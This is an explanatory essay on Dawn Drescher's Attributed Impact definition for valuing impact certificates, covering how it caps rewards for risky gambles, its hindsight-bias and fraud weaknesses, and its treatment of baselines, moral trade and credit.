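# Attributed Impact: Dawn Drescher's definition of what an impact certificate is worth

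## Impact certificates and the problem of rewarding lucky gambles

Attributed Impact is a definition of what the buyer of an impact certificate pays for. An impact certificate is a tradable contract that records who owns what share of the good done by one specified project. Dawn Drescher, of the Impact Markets project at the organisation GoodX, wrote the definition for markets where people would trade these certificates. She published it in March 2022 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In the current version she calls it the Impact Attribution Norm.

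Drescher wrote her definition to address a flaw in markets for impact certificates. A certificate may be worth a fortune if its project goes well, but if the project ends in disaster, the certificate is worth nothing, the same as if the project had merely been useless. People who trade certificates therefore have a reason to back dangerous projects and hope for the best. Drescher's main remedy is to cap a project's value at what people could reasonably have expected of it before it began.

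### How an impact market works

A foundation normally reads proposals, guesses which ones will succeed and pays in advance. In an impact market it pays afterwards. *Toward Impact Markets*, the essay in which Drescher sets out the definition, follows an imaginary distribution of bednets by the Against Malaria Foundation. (She had not asked the charity, and she doubts that work as safe as bednets would suit such a market.)

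The charity first checks that some retroactive funders still want net distributions. A retroactive funder, or retro funder, is an altruistic buyer who pays for a project's impact once the project has shown results. The charity is the issuer, which means it carries out the project and creates the certificate. It decides how to split the impact among its staff, partners and funders, writes the certificate, and sends a share to the partner organisation that will hand out the nets. A venture capital firm, the investor, pays for the distribution in return for a share. A year later the nets are in place, and a retro funder who likes the result buys pieces of the certificate from every holder. If the price is high enough, the venture firm makes a profit.

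An altruist would pay the firm a profit because the firm has carried the risk of failure. Drescher imagines a funder of conferences who needs a day to assess each proposed team and is right about one time in five. If each conference costs $20,000 and the funder pays in advance, every conference that turns out well takes $100,000 and five days of work. If the funder pays afterwards, they can give $100,000 for the good one and still be better off, because they have saved five days and kept the money invested in the meantime. An investor who backed all five would break even at that price, and one who was better at picking organisers would make money. Drescher thinks the arrangement could make funding ten or a hundred times as efficient for funders who expect most of their grants to fail. This is a rough guess, but it explains why she continued with the idea despite the risks.

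Drescher compares the market to a prize contest with seed investors. Retro funders announce a prize pool and describe the contributions they want to see. Contestants who can't afford to do the work alone raise money and recruit collaborators by promising investors and collaborators part of the prize.

The certificates are an older idea. Paul Christiano (2014), in *Certificates of impact*, proposed that anyone who does something good could declare themselves the owner of a matching certificate, and that altruists should treat owning the certificate for a deed as equivalent to doing the deed. Someone who would spend $100 to do a good deed should then be just as willing to pay $100 to a person who has already done it. Early the next year, he and Katja Grace invited applications in *$10k of experimental EA funding* and bought certificates in rounds.

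Christiano's own example contains the problem that Drescher later tried to remove. Investors finance a malaria vaccine, the vaccine works, and a philanthropist buys the certificate for what it would have been worth, in hindsight, to develop the vaccine. Hindsight makes the purchase safe for the philanthropist, but it also means the price doesn't reflect any danger the project happened to escape.

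### What a certificate must specify

Drescher writes that impact certificates are contracts like any other, and she admits to some annoyance with people who treasure them for their own sake. She compares impact to wine, and a certificate to the bottle that makes the wine possible to sell. Custom and contract give a winery the credit for its wine, although employees, ancestors, meteorologists and insects all contributed to it.

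Drescher drew up four rules with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who later co-wrote the best-known critique of impact markets. A certificate should be as clear and concrete as possible. Only the people who together hold the legal rights in whatever produced the impact should issue it. Owners should be able to "consume" a certificate, retiring it so that nobody can sell it again. Certificates should also require no changes to existing financial markets. Drescher considers the first two rules crucial and is unsure whether the market needs the other two.

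In practice, an impact certificate covers a bounded set of actions with a clear owner, a start and an end, and preferably a product that a buyer can check. A particular version of a paper or book fits well, but founding an organisation does not, because it goes on indefinitely. Outreach is awkward too, since most of its effect depends on other people's later choices, and those people may want the credit for them.

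Drescher gives three sample wordings for a certificate. The good one says that person A will publish a paper, written with person B, proving a stated result within a stated year. It also says that A is selling half of the impact, that B owns the other half, and that there are no funders outside the market and no conflicts of interest. A buyer therefore knows who owns what, when the work will end and what it will produce. The importance of the result may stay uncertain for centuries, but traders can price that uncertainty.

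In Drescher's middling example, Eve will hand out 1,000 copies of a vegan leaflet at Barbican Station in London between April 1 and August 1, 2022. The group behind the leaflet has waived its claims, and Eve will sell 90% of the impact and keep 10% to satisfy readers who change their diet and want a share. This describes her actions precisely, but ownership of the impact is still a problem. Some of Eve's readers may start leafleting themselves and sell certificates for that, and then two sets of buyers will have paid for some of the same effects. Eve's reserved 10% would have to be worth an enormous amount to settle all such claims.

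In the example of bad wording, a superhero called Hancock promises to use his superpowers "to do something for animal rights". Investors can't tell whether to price this like a corporate campaign or a stack of leaflets. Worse, the wording could cover very harmful acts, so Drescher thinks the certificate's impact is probably negative whatever Hancock does. A certificate for an active organisation's whole future, or for a living person's whole life, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

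Vague wording also makes it easier to sell the same impact twice. Someone could sell "a fundraiser for Rethink Priorities" (a research organisation) and later "a fundraiser at a vertical farming expo" when both were the same event. Drescher hopes that independent auditors will eventually catch such cases.

### The distribution mismatch

Even a perfectly worded certificate can reward a reckless project. Ofer Givoli put numbers on this in the discussion of *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, the critique that Givoli and Cotton-Barratt published in June 2022. Take a net-negative project, one whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. It has a 10% chance of ending well, in which case its certificates will fetch $1 million. Otherwise they will fetch nothing. Leaving aside interest and any dislike of risk, they are worth today

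0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $100,000.

That sum does not include the size of the harm. Suppose success is worth $1 million to the world and failure does $1 million of damage. The project's expected value is then minus $800,000. If failure does $100 million of damage, the expected value is about minus $90 million. The certificates are worth $100,000 in both cases, so if the project costs $50,000 to run, an investor who cares only about money should fund it, even if everyone in the market agrees that it is a terrible idea.

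Givoli gave the figures in response to the hope that short sellers, traders who profit when a price falls, would drive down the price of such certificates. Short sellers would have no reason to do this, because anyone who sells these certificates short at less than $100,000 loses money on average, even if they are right about the harm.

Drescher calls the problem the distribution mismatch. There is no limit to the harm a project can do, but its investors can lose only what they put in. Venture investors are already in this position. They lose only their stake if a company fails but may make a thousand times as much if it does very well, so they back a hundred unlikely companies in the hope that one succeeds. Drescher compares the market to a first-aid quiz that counts only correct answers, where someone who ticks every box gets full marks even though giving all those treatments would kill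 most patients.

The same holds for people who sell impact. An issuer could start many very risky projects and put only the lucky ones on the market. Selling only the successes is natural even with the best intentions. In *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a crypto investor who had given about $40,000 in a year, mainly to AI safety work, announced a plan to sell the impact of the successful grants once a market existed and spend the proceeds on further grants. Nothing suggests that any of those grants were dangerous, but if one had done harm, under such a plan it would have counted only as a grant with nothing to sell.

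The incentive gets worse when the possible harm is human extinction, because an investor who loses money when the world ends could not have spent it anyway. Drescher calls this the anthropic version, meaning that it depends on which futures the investor survives in. Suppose that a project has a 10% chance of success worth $1 million, a 60% chance of coming to nothing and a 30% chance of killing everyone. An investor who disregards the last case sees a one-in-seven chance of $1 million, so the danger raises the certificates' value to that investor from $100,000 to about $143,000.

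Drescher worries that investors won't hold back, because they won't believe that their own money makes extinction more likely. If markets are efficient, someone else will supply any money they withhold, so each investor can reason that the project will go ahead regardless. People make the same argument against selling shares in harmful companies, and Christiano has criticised it. Even if the argument is unsound, dangerous projects could still get funded if enough investors find it convincing.

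One commenter on the June 2022 critique compared impact markets with limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested in it but not their other assets. Like an impact certificate, a stake in such a company can't fall below zero in value, and its owners can take risks and keep the gains without bearing all the losses. Owners originally had full liability, and the usual argument for limiting it was that too few people would otherwise back new ventures. The commenter saw the same benefit in impact markets.

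The mechanics do match, but the comparison is weaker as a defence of impact markets because companies face other checks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a start-up usually grows if its product is good and stops if it is bad, and that people it injures can sue. The critics worry about projects that could do lasting harm on the first attempt, without ever growing. Givoli added that if a project gets money only because an impact market exists, no ordinary altruistic funder chose to support it, which makes it more likely to be harmful. Givoli conceded that some of these projects will be good ones that the funders never came across, but the market can't reliably separate them from the harmful ones.

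Drescher thinks charities are in some ways more hazardous than companies, because a company can often argue that a competitor would soon have done the same thing, and charities have fewer competitors. But she also notes that long-running prize contests have the same mismatch and have not yet caused a world-ending disaster. She finds this reassuring, though she would like someone to study what harm the contests have done.

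### From the first warnings to a definition

The problem had come up under Christiano's original post, *Certificates of impact*. One commenter objected that the scheme would encourage risky altruistic projects, such as making big political changes or developing dangerous technology. Another imagined saving the life of someone who turns out to be an axe murderer, and pointed out that the owner of that certificate could hide it. The reply was that the system indeed offered no protection against people who do bad things, and that this was a job for the law.

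Givoli and Cotton-Barratt say Ryan Carey was probably the first to point out the risk. In a short forum note in October 2020, Givoli explained that if buyers ignore past dangers that never materialized, the certificates of a harmful project can be valuable from the day it starts.

Drescher and her colleagues on the Impact Markets team say they spent June 2021 to March 2022 working almost exclusively on the downsides of their proposal. While her essay was still an unpublished draft, she outlined Attributed Impact in the comments on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*. She credited Givoli with pointing out the mismatch, which she said had been her main headache for months. She presented the definition as one of five imperfect safeguards she hoped to combine.

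The Google document version of the essay contains version 0.2 of the definition and a note that the authoritative copy is now on the EA Forum. The forum copy contains version 0.3. According to the Google document, the name is capitalized to show that it is a technical term and that "impact that we attribute to someone" does not capture its full meaning.

Both versions name the same four properties that Drescher wanted a definition of impact to have:

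1. It leads investors to value impact in proportion to the gains from moral trade that it has produced. Moral trade is cooperation between people with different values that leaves each of them better off by their own values.
2. It leads them to go by the idealised preferences of all affected groups, roughly what people would want on reflection and with better information, and not by the preferences that their present choices reveal.
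3. It is an attractor, so that more and more investors come to adopt it over time, perhaps without noticing.
4. It stays close to what people already mean by "someone's impact" and makes that meaning more precise.

None of the four mentions gambling, but Drescher treats the distribution mismatch as a special case of missing moral trade. An investor who bets on the one good outcome in ten gains at the expense of everyone who would have to live with the other nine, none of whom had any part in the bargain. A price proportional to the gains from moral trade would have to count their losses.

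The third property matters a lot because nobody can force buyers to use the definition. Drescher was counting on the definition to spread, which seems much more likely if most people would recognise it as a careful statement of what they already believed.

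## The lower of two estimates, made before and after the action

To remove the reward for lucky gambles, Drescher asks buyers to estimate a project's impact twice and to value it at the lower figure. Version 0.2 of the definition, in the Google document copy of *Toward Impact Markets*, takes the minimum of what people could expect of the project at two moments: when the issuers decided to act, and now. As a formula,

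value = min(ex ante impact, ex post impact).

Ex ante impact is what people could reasonably have expected when the issuers made their decision. Ex post impact is what they expect today, knowing what has happened since. It is still an expectation because a project's effects can remain uncertain long after the work is finished. For example, a conference may have ended with excellent feedback, but nobody yet knows what the attendees will do with what they learned. The ex post estimate therefore changes as evidence comes in. The ex ante estimate is fixed at the time of the decision, so it limits the attributed impact even if later evidence is better than expected.

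A certificate is worth something only if both estimates are positive. Nobody has a reason to buy negative impact, so in practice the price stops at zero. In the milder version of Givoli's gamble, the expected value was minus $800,000. If that project succeeds, its ex post impact is $1 million, but a buyer who follows the rule uses the lower figure and pays nothing. An investor who foresees this has no reason to fund the project. Running dozens of such projects and offering only the winners for sale doesn't help either, since each winner has the same negative ex ante impact.

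The rule also covers projects that might kill everyone. Investors may disregard the futures in which they die, but the buyer's ex ante estimate includes those futures, so the certificate is worthless even if everyone survives.

### Whose estimate counts

Market participants make the estimates. Drescher writes that issuers have a reason to lie about what they knew, but that the lie gains them nothing if enough market participants think they should have known better. An issuer has to argue in writing, in the certificate or attached to it, that the median market participant could reasonably expect the action to do good, and buyers then check the argument.

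In Drescher's example, buyers assess a certificate a month after the issuers finished their project. They first imagine themselves in the issuers' position before the project and ask what benefits and drawbacks they would have foreseen. They then make a second estimate from the present, when some of the drawbacks they worried about have not occurred but some of the best outcomes have become less likely. Both estimates are positive and so close that the buyers can't tell which is lower, and they bid what their budgets allow.

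Investors who want a profit will look harder, and may try to prove that the issuer hid private information or that no one could have known something everyone assumes was known at the time. They will also look for new evidence about results. In one of Drescher's examples, an issuer sells 500 pins with animal rights messages at a convention and donates the proceeds, believing that the money did most of the good. Most investors care more about the 500 people they think the message reached. One investor finds photos of many people wearing several pins each, concludes that the issuer reached far fewer than 500 people, and bets against the certificate before publishing the discovery.

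Drescher compares Attributed Impact to the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, in which you know something if you believe it, have good reason to believe it, and are right. Issuers earn Attributed Impact if they expected their project to do good, had good reason to expect it, and did in fact do good. Their written argument provides the justification, and the market determines over time whether they were right. This definition is meant to exclude people who do good by accident, people who take bets that could just as well turn out terribly, and people who talk themselves into optimism by not doing any research.

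Drescher illustrates the idea with a doctor who gives someone with a mild headache a drug that kills 99 patients out of 100. The patient survives and the headache goes away. The doctor still acted wrongly, because the action is judged by the outcome the doctor could expect. Drescher calls this view expectational consequentialism, and in reply to her critics she said that most effective altruists find it intuitively obvious. The minimum rule is stricter than the view it comes from, because a doctor who prescribes the best available drug to a patient who dies anyway has done nothing wrong but would have no impact to sell.

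### Three bets with numbers

The rule's effects depend a lot on the kind of risk a project takes. The figures below are illustrations and don't come from Drescher. They assume at first that buyers pay one unit of money per unit of impact.

Suppose a project has even odds of doing 100 units of good or 120 units of harm. Its ex ante impact is

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10,

so its certificate is worthless even after a success. In a market without the rule, the same certificate would be worth 50 before the project starts, because investors would have an even chance of selling for 100.

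If the possible harm is 98 instead of 120, the ex ante impact rises to +1, which makes the project barely worth doing. After a success, the certificate is worth 1, the lower of 1 and 100. Investors expect half of that, so they will have little interest in it. This seems like the right result for a project that could easily have done harm instead.

The rule does worse with projects that are unlikely to succeed but do no harm if they fail. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise does nothing. Its ex ante impact is 20, twice its cost, so an altruist should want it to go ahead. But the rule caps the value of a success at 20, so investors expect only 0.2 × 20 = 4 and won't invest. Without the cap, they would expect 20.

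Under Drescher's formula, the risk of failure counts against investors twice, though she doesn't make this calculation. The risk lowers the estimate made before the action, which caps the certificate's value, and the project may still fail and leave investors with nothing. If a project succeeds with probability *p* and a success does *V* units of good, investors expect *p*²*V* rather than *pV*. The proportional shortfall grows as success becomes less likely, which is awkward because Drescher thinks impact markets are best for long shots.

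Funders can correct for this by paying more per unit of impact. At 2.5 units of money per unit of impact, the investors in the long shot break even. At five, a success sells for 100, and their expected revenue is again 20, the project's full ex ante impact. Drescher's funder of conferences could afford the same multiple for the one conference in five that succeeded. Under the minimum rule, investors won't take part without a price like that. The definition allows this. Drescher notes that impact has no natural unit, and she imagines a funder who raises a prize pool from $1,000 to $10,000 to $100,000 until interesting submissions arrive.

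The same multiple can't suit every project. A funder who pays five for each unit of impact would also pay 100 for a project that was certain to do 20 units of good at a cost of 10. The multiple has to be the inverse of the chance of success, so two for an even chance and five for a chance of one in five. That adjustment gives investors good incentives. The project that risked 98 units of harm sells for 2 after a success, so its investors expect to receive 1, which equals its ex ante impact, and the project that risked 120 remains worthless. But funders then have to estimate each project's chance of success as well as its expected impact, and impact markets were supposed to spare them much of that work.

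In *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander (2022) sets no upper limit on the price of long shots. He imagines malaria charities that each want $1 million. A quarter will succeed and produce $5 million in benefits each, and the rest will produce nothing. A foundation that pays in advance spends $4 million per success. An investor who is twice as good at picking winners spends $2 million per success, so the two should be able to agree on a price between $2 million and $4 million.

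Under the minimum rule, the price depends on whose odds the buyers use. By the foundation's odds, the ex ante impact of each charity is $1.25 million, and if buyers pay a dollar per dollar of benefit, the investor loses money on her successes. By her own odds, the ceiling is $2.5 million and she makes a profit. Drescher wants funders to reward people who notice opportunities everyone else has missed. To do so under the minimum rule, funders would have to credit such an investor for what she knew rather than adopt the average opinion of the time.

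### A ceiling or an entry test

In version 0.3, Drescher reworded the rule to say that buyers value an action positively only if it was "robustly positive in anticipation". The five clauses of the definition no longer mention a minimum, and she removed the remark about a cap from her plain-language summary. Her commentary, however, still describes the value as the minimum of the ex ante and ex post estimates. In June 2022, she confirmed to Givoli that she planned to tell retro funders to treat ex ante value as an upper bound.

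So she probably still means a ceiling. But someone who reads only the five clauses could reasonably take them as an entry test, in which a project that looked good enough beforehand earns its whole ex post impact and any other project earns nothing. The prices after a success would then be quite different:

| Project | Ex ante impact | Price with no rule | Price with a ceiling | Price with an entry test |
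|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of +100 or −120 | −10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Even odds of +100 or −98 | +1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 20% chance of +100, otherwise 0 | +20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The entry test makes the harmless long shot worth funding, because its investors expect 20 from a project that costs 10, and funders don't need to work out a special multiple. But investors in the project that risks 98 units of harm now expect 50, even though its expected benefit to the world is only 1 unit. They therefore have nearly the same incentive to gamble as in a market with no rule.

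Drescher could reply that a coin toss with so much harm on one side isn't "robustly" positive, and her one-sentence summary of version 0.3 does ask that an action be widely regarded as "non-risky". That would exclude the project. But she gives no threshold, so buyers would have to choose one. Under an entry test, a project just below the threshold earns nothing while a nearly identical one just above it earns the full price, so issuers will work hard to get over it. With a ceiling, a small error in the ex ante estimate causes only a small error in the price.

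### Success by accident and by fraud

The comparison with justified true belief raises the Gettier problem, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Drescher looked for a version that people could exploit in an impact market. She didn't find one she considered realistic, but her attempts are a good test of the rule.

In the first, Aanya Altruist reviews more than 450 studies and concludes that a gene called 5-HTTLPR is associated with depression. She develops a school screening programme that tells children with certain versions of the gene how to get therapy. Biology teachers love it, and she sells the impact. The gene later turns out to have nothing to do with depression. But many of the children who received the information become depressed anyway, at the ordinary rate for the population, and they start therapy much more often than they otherwise would.

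Aanya's certificate keeps its value because her ex ante case was as good as her field could make it and the programme did help, though not for the reason she gave. The minimum rule compares only the sizes of the two estimates, so the reasons behind them don't have to match. Drescher expects such cases to be rare, since effective interventions are too scarce for people to find many by accident, and she sees no harm in paying for the cases that do occur.

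The other two cases involve fraud. In one, someone discovers a natural carbon sink that will start to absorb carbon dioxide within a few years. They build a machine that nobody understands, give investors an explanation that is just plausible enough, switch the machine on when the sink becomes active, and claim the credit. In the other, someone secretly builds many useless machines and waits for a near-disaster. When a hurricane turns away just before it reaches the shore, they reveal the nearest machine and say they were testing it on the hurricane.

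Drescher's remedy is preregistration. Issuers should create the certificate before the impact occurs, which she thinks should be normal practice anyway, and buyers should pay less for certificates created later. This works well against the hurricane machine, because its owner would have to say beforehand which storm it would divert. The owner could register a machine for every storm, but then the public record would show all the storms that came ashore.

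It helps much less against the fake carbon machine. The fraudster knows when the sink will start, so they can register the certificate years ahead, and the accurate prediction will make the machine look more convincing. To prevent this, buyers would have to refuse to give a high ex ante estimate to a machine they don't understand. Otherwise, the fraud lasts until somebody finds the natural sink. The ex post estimate then falls to zero, and whoever holds the certificate bears the loss. Drescher acknowledges that the definition isn't meant to detect lies.

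### Hindsight bias

Honest buyers can also get the ex ante estimate wrong, because they make it after they have seen the result. Drescher acknowledges in version 0.2 that people tend to think they would have foreseen what happened, and even misremember their own predictions as better than they were. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Givoli and Cotton-Barratt object that this bias can easily lead retro funders to overestimate how good a harmful gamble looked at the start if it happens to end well. Investors can predict this overestimate, which makes the certificate attractive before anyone knows how the project will end.

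It doesn't take much bias to matter. Consider again the project with even odds of +100 or −120, and suppose that after its success buyers remember the odds as 60 to 40. Its ex ante impact then seems to be

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = +12.

A certificate that should be worthless now sells for 12 with a ceiling, and for 100 with an entry test.

Drescher's reply relies on a proposal by the economist Phil Trammell. Issuers who register their certificates in advance could also open a prediction market, where traders bet on the project's impact and the price serves as a forecast. Retro funders could later look up what traders expected before the project began, instead of relying on memory. Since the record would be public, investors would also have less reason to hope that funders would overvalue a certificate by mistake.

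Social scientists have tried something similar. Counts (2019) describes a platform that Stefano DellaVigna, a behavioural economist at Berkeley, and his colleagues built to collect forecasts of research results before the studies are run. When researchers present new findings, audiences often tell them that everybody knew this already, and DellaVigna suspects that most of them would have said the same about the opposite result. He describes the platform in Times Higher Education's *Prediction markets offered as boost to science integrity* as essentially an attempt to tackle hindsight bias.

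The idea is sensible, but it is harder to apply to charitable projects than to studies. A study ends with a result that forecasters can compare with their predictions. People may dispute a project's impact for decades, so someone has to decide how the bets pay out. If they pay according to the certificate's eventual price, which can't go below zero, traders will ignore the possible harm just as investors do. To prevent this, the payout would have to fall further for a disaster than for a failure. Even then, traders would have no reason to price in human extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect. For the most dangerous projects, Trammell's proposal would probably give retro funders an overly optimistic forecast.

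### Gambling to save a failing project

Givoli found another weakness while Drescher's essay was still a draft. In the comments on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, Givoli described a project that has a clearly positive ex ante impact but is failing in some ordinary way. Unless something dramatic happens, its ex post impact will be zero. The people who run it own some of the certificates, so they may try something new and dangerous with a small chance of an enormous benefit.

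Suppose that a project had an ex ante impact of 20 but is now expected to achieve nothing. Its leaders can take a gamble that is equally likely to have an impact of +100 or −120. The certificate is worth 20 if the gamble succeeds, the lower of 20 and 100, and they get nothing if it fails. They therefore expect 10 from gambling and nothing otherwise, while the world loses 10 on average. The ex ante ceiling doesn't deter them, because buyers base it on the prospects of the original, harmless plan.

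Givoli suggested taking the minimum over every moment from the decision to the present, not just the two ends. When the leaders began their gamble, a well-informed observer would have expected minus 10, so the certificate would be worthless whatever happened afterwards. Givoli saw that this would not remove the incentive completely, because some investors might overestimate the gamble throughout. Givoli also thought that someone might need the power to cancel certificates that issuers had already sold.

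The change would also penalize teams that genuinely recover from setbacks. A team might lose its venue a month before a conference, appear for a week to have failed, and then find another venue and run an excellent event. Under Givoli's version, its certificate could never be worth more than people expected during that week. Investors would have to worry about every temporary setback, in addition to the discount they already face for projects that are unlikely to succeed.

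Drescher didn't adopt the suggestion. She first thought the case was about issuers who lie about what they did, and Givoli explained that nobody in it lies or keeps anything secret. She then answered that a new action falls outside the old certificate, and went back to the example of leafleting at Barbican Station. In July the issuers realise that leafleting doesn't achieve much, so they openly blow up a slaughterhouse instead. A retro funder will reply that the certificate is for leaflets. The issuers could create a new certificate for the explosion, but its ex ante impact would have to include the risk of killing people and animals, the likely prison sentences and the damage to the movement's reputation, so investors would be reluctant to buy it.

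This answer works well for leaflets, where the certificate specifies the action, the place and the dates. It is weaker when a certificate promises a result and leaves the method open. Researchers who have sold the impact of a future paper could switch to a more dangerous experiment if the first one fails, and still deliver the paper they promised.

The answer fails for a certificate that covers a whole organisation. Givoli's example was a certificate for creating an AI safety organisation that later carries out a risky intervention nobody planned at the start. The intervention is part of what the organisation does, so the old certificate covers it and the old ceiling still applies. Buyers could have allowed for such a gamble in their first estimate, and Drescher expects them to value these certificates very low because an organisation's strategy can change so much. But a new gamble doesn't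 lower an estimate they have already made.

Drescher responded that nobody should issue such certificates. She thinks an organisation should sell the impact of each activity separately, as a company sells its products. In her view, people who want a stake in the whole organisation should buy its shares or a security that tracks the total value of its certificates. The dangerous intervention would then need its own certificate, and buyers would judge it by what they could have expected when the organisation decided to go ahead.

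## Whose interests count, what the baseline is, and who gets the credit

To make Drescher's two estimates, buyers need to know whose gains and losses to include, what would have happened without the project, and who owns the result. Drescher answers these questions in the remaining clauses of her definition, where she also explains how buyers should bargain on behalf of people who can't take part.

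### Moral trade

In *Toward Impact Markets*, Drescher describes impact in version 0.2 of her definition as a change in the total supply of all public goods. In version 0.3 she defines it as the gains from moral trade and asks buyers to consider every being with interests, whatever its species and whenever it lives, even if it takes no part in the market. Her aim hardly changed, since she had already explained the version 0.2 wording as an attempt to capture gains from moral trade. She also admitted that the "all" in that wording might be too ambitious, because no market can make people respect a good that none of them knows about.

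The new wording does make it clearer that a total can rise while somebody loses. A project that gives one group 100 units and takes 20 from another raises the total by 80, but it is a trade only if the losers would accept the result, for instance because the winners compensate them.

Drescher imagines a charity that protects a species of predator. Conservationists like this, but it harms the prey, who are far more numerous and probably just as able to suffer. Another charity protects the prey, say by making the predators infertile. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the predator charity does 10 units of good by the conservationists' values and 10 units of harm by the values of people who care about the prey, and that the prey charity does the reverse. If each sells its certificate to its own supporters for the price of 10 units, funders pay for 20 units in total, even though the two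 projects cancel out. Buyers who follow Drescher's definition would pay nothing for either. She thinks the conservationists should instead protect a species that mostly eats fruit, because the other side would have no reason to undo that work.

Sometimes the people a project harms have no funders to represent them. Drescher writes that if impact markets had existed a few decades ago, people who feared nuclear power might have used them to promote coal. Retro funders who didn't worry about climate change would have paid, and nobody in the market would have represented later generations. Those generations' losses still count under the definition. Research into safer reactors would have addressed the fear of accidents without warming the climate. Drescher also wants opponents to talk before they trade, because one side may turn out to be mistaken and lose interest in its project.

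The definition doesn't quite fit a project that benefits one moral view and makes no difference to the rest, because nobody trades anything and so there are strictly no gains from trade. In a reply to a reader, Drescher imagined someone who cares enormously about the tidiness of their own walled garden, which matters to nobody else. Helping to tidy it still seems worth something. She would count such projects as positive "because why not", and expects them to be rare or small. The exception is harmless, but it suggests that she wants to reward benefits that come without uncompensated harm, whether or not anyone traded to get them.

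A more serious problem is that hardly any project would meet Drescher's standard for harmlessness if it were taken literally. She tells issuers to argue that their action is "good or neutral across all moral views and interests", or that they have offset any harm in ways the participants would accept. The bednets in her example carry insecticide, and she lists invertebrates among the beings whose interests investors tend to overlook. Eve's vegan leaflets, if they work, take business from livestock farmers. A mathematical proof might pass, unless somebody found a harmful use for it.

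Drescher calls her plain-language summary of this rule a slight oversimplification, and her one-sentence version of the definition requires only that people "widely" regard the impact as good. On that looser reading, issuers have to answer the serious objections and can't choose a single flattering metric. This seems workable and still excludes the predator charity. But buyers have to decide which objections are serious, and people who disagree about the value of insects will disagree about that too.

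### The baseline

Buyers also have to compare the project with what would have happened without it, and an issuer can try to manipulate the comparison. Drescher imagines an attacker who disrupts cryptocurrency markets so regularly that everyone expects the attacks, then skips a few and sells the impact of skipping them. If each attack does 50 units of damage and buyers take the attacker's habits as the baseline, each skipped attack is worth 50 units.

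In version 0.2, Drescher therefore has buyers take as their baseline the course of events that would least surprise an observer who knows nothing about the issuer, the project or the dates. As the observer, she suggests the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In version 0.3 she suggests the lexicographer Erin McKean, or anyone else who has never heard of the issuer. Such an observer doesn't expect a given person to attack a market on a given day. If one person in a million would attack, a day without an attack is worth 0.00005 units. The attacker could raise that figure only by turning a large part of society into attackers.

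Drescher worries less about extortion than about the distribution mismatch, because attackers can often extort funders without an impact market. But even a failed attempt can do harm, so she wants retro funders to announce in advance that they won't pay. She repeats a story she hadn't checked, that companies in the EU's carbon market at first polluted more, or exaggerated their pollution, to claim cheap reductions later.

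The stranger's ignorance becomes a disadvantage when an issuer really has prevented something unusual. Suppose an engineer discovers that a particular dam has a four in five chance of failing this year, and repairs it. A failure would do 1,000 units of harm, so the repair is worth 800. A stranger who knows only that one dam in 10,000 fails each year would value the repair at 0.1. An organisation that checked 10,000 dams and repaired the weak ones would get roughly the right credit in total, because it would prevent one failure on average and receive 0.1 for each dam. But the engineer would get almost nothing for knowing that this dam was weak, even though impact markets were supposed to reward people with that kind of knowledge.

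The engineer probably does better under version 0.3. Drescher now asks for a baseline that seems "ordinary by broad societal standards", and excludes baselines that the issuer can easily influence or merely claims. The engineer has an independent inspection report and didn't cause the cracks, whereas the attacker decides whether an attack takes place. But a dam failure isn't ordinary, so a strict reader would pay the engineer very little. A more generous reader could be tricked into paying someone who secretly weakens a dam in order to repair it, since that person would also have a convincing inspection report.

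### Credit and the duty to make a case

Drescher sees no objective way to decide who an impact belongs to, so she relies on law, contracts and custom. In version 0.2 she described impact as a "responsibility" that claimants must justify. In version 0.3 she put ownership and the argument for the project's value in separate clauses.

By custom, only a paper's authors get credit for it. Drescher worries that if only authors can sell the impact, reviewers and people who suggest ideas in conversation will keep those ideas to themselves and work on their own papers. Organisations might stop helping one another for the same reason. She proposes that contributors negotiate a division that none of them could improve on by leaving the group, which game theorists call an allocation in the core. She also promised 1% of her essay's impact to each person she thanked in it. Negotiating a division is much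 harder when contributors are dead, anonymous or too numerous to ask.

Issuers have to write the argument for their own projects and cite the version of the definition they used, so retro funders only have to look for weaknesses. Drescher hoped that working through the definition for every certificate would also lead people to treat it as the ordinary meaning of impact.

### Bargaining for people who are absent

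Drescher advises issuers to talk to the other parties if at all possible. When issuers have to guess what an absent party would accept, she asks them to assume that the party favours a noncausal decision theory and the Kalai bargaining solution.

Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it would cause. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, illustrates an alternative with two artificial agents that run identical code and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents can't influence each other, so a causal reasoner betrays. But identical agents will choose alike, so if each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, both cooperate and end up better off. Treutlein applies the same reasoning to beings in distant parts of the universe who can never communicate.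 Each can promote a mixture of everyone's goals, because doing so is evidence that others like it are doing the same.

Drescher wants buyers to be able to count bargains of this kind. A buyer who assumes that a person who can't respond is a causal reasoner can't expect that person to cooperate, so there is no bargain and no gain to count. Drescher is unsure which decision theory to recommend but thinks it is probably not causal decision theory. In a reply to critics, the Impact Markets team mentioned "something broadly akin to UDT". UDT is updateless decision theory, in which you follow the policy you would have chosen before learning your own situation.

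The assumption makes most sense for people who reason in similar ways. It is hard to see how a funder's choice could be evidence about the choices of a gazelle or a mosquito. Drescher explicitly includes animals' interests in the definition, so they would count even if animals could never reciprocate.

Treating choices as evidence also means that they can be evidence about the past. Drescher notes that if someone unexpectedly commits a murder, it becomes more likely that similar people have murdered before. She didn't want the same reasoning to count against historians who study murders. She thinks it doesn't, because the murders they study are enough to explain their research, so the research isn't evidence of any others. If that argument fails, she would rather correct the definition than blame historians.

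A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing among deals that leave everyone better off. The Nash solution picks the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and the Kalai solution gives them equal gains.

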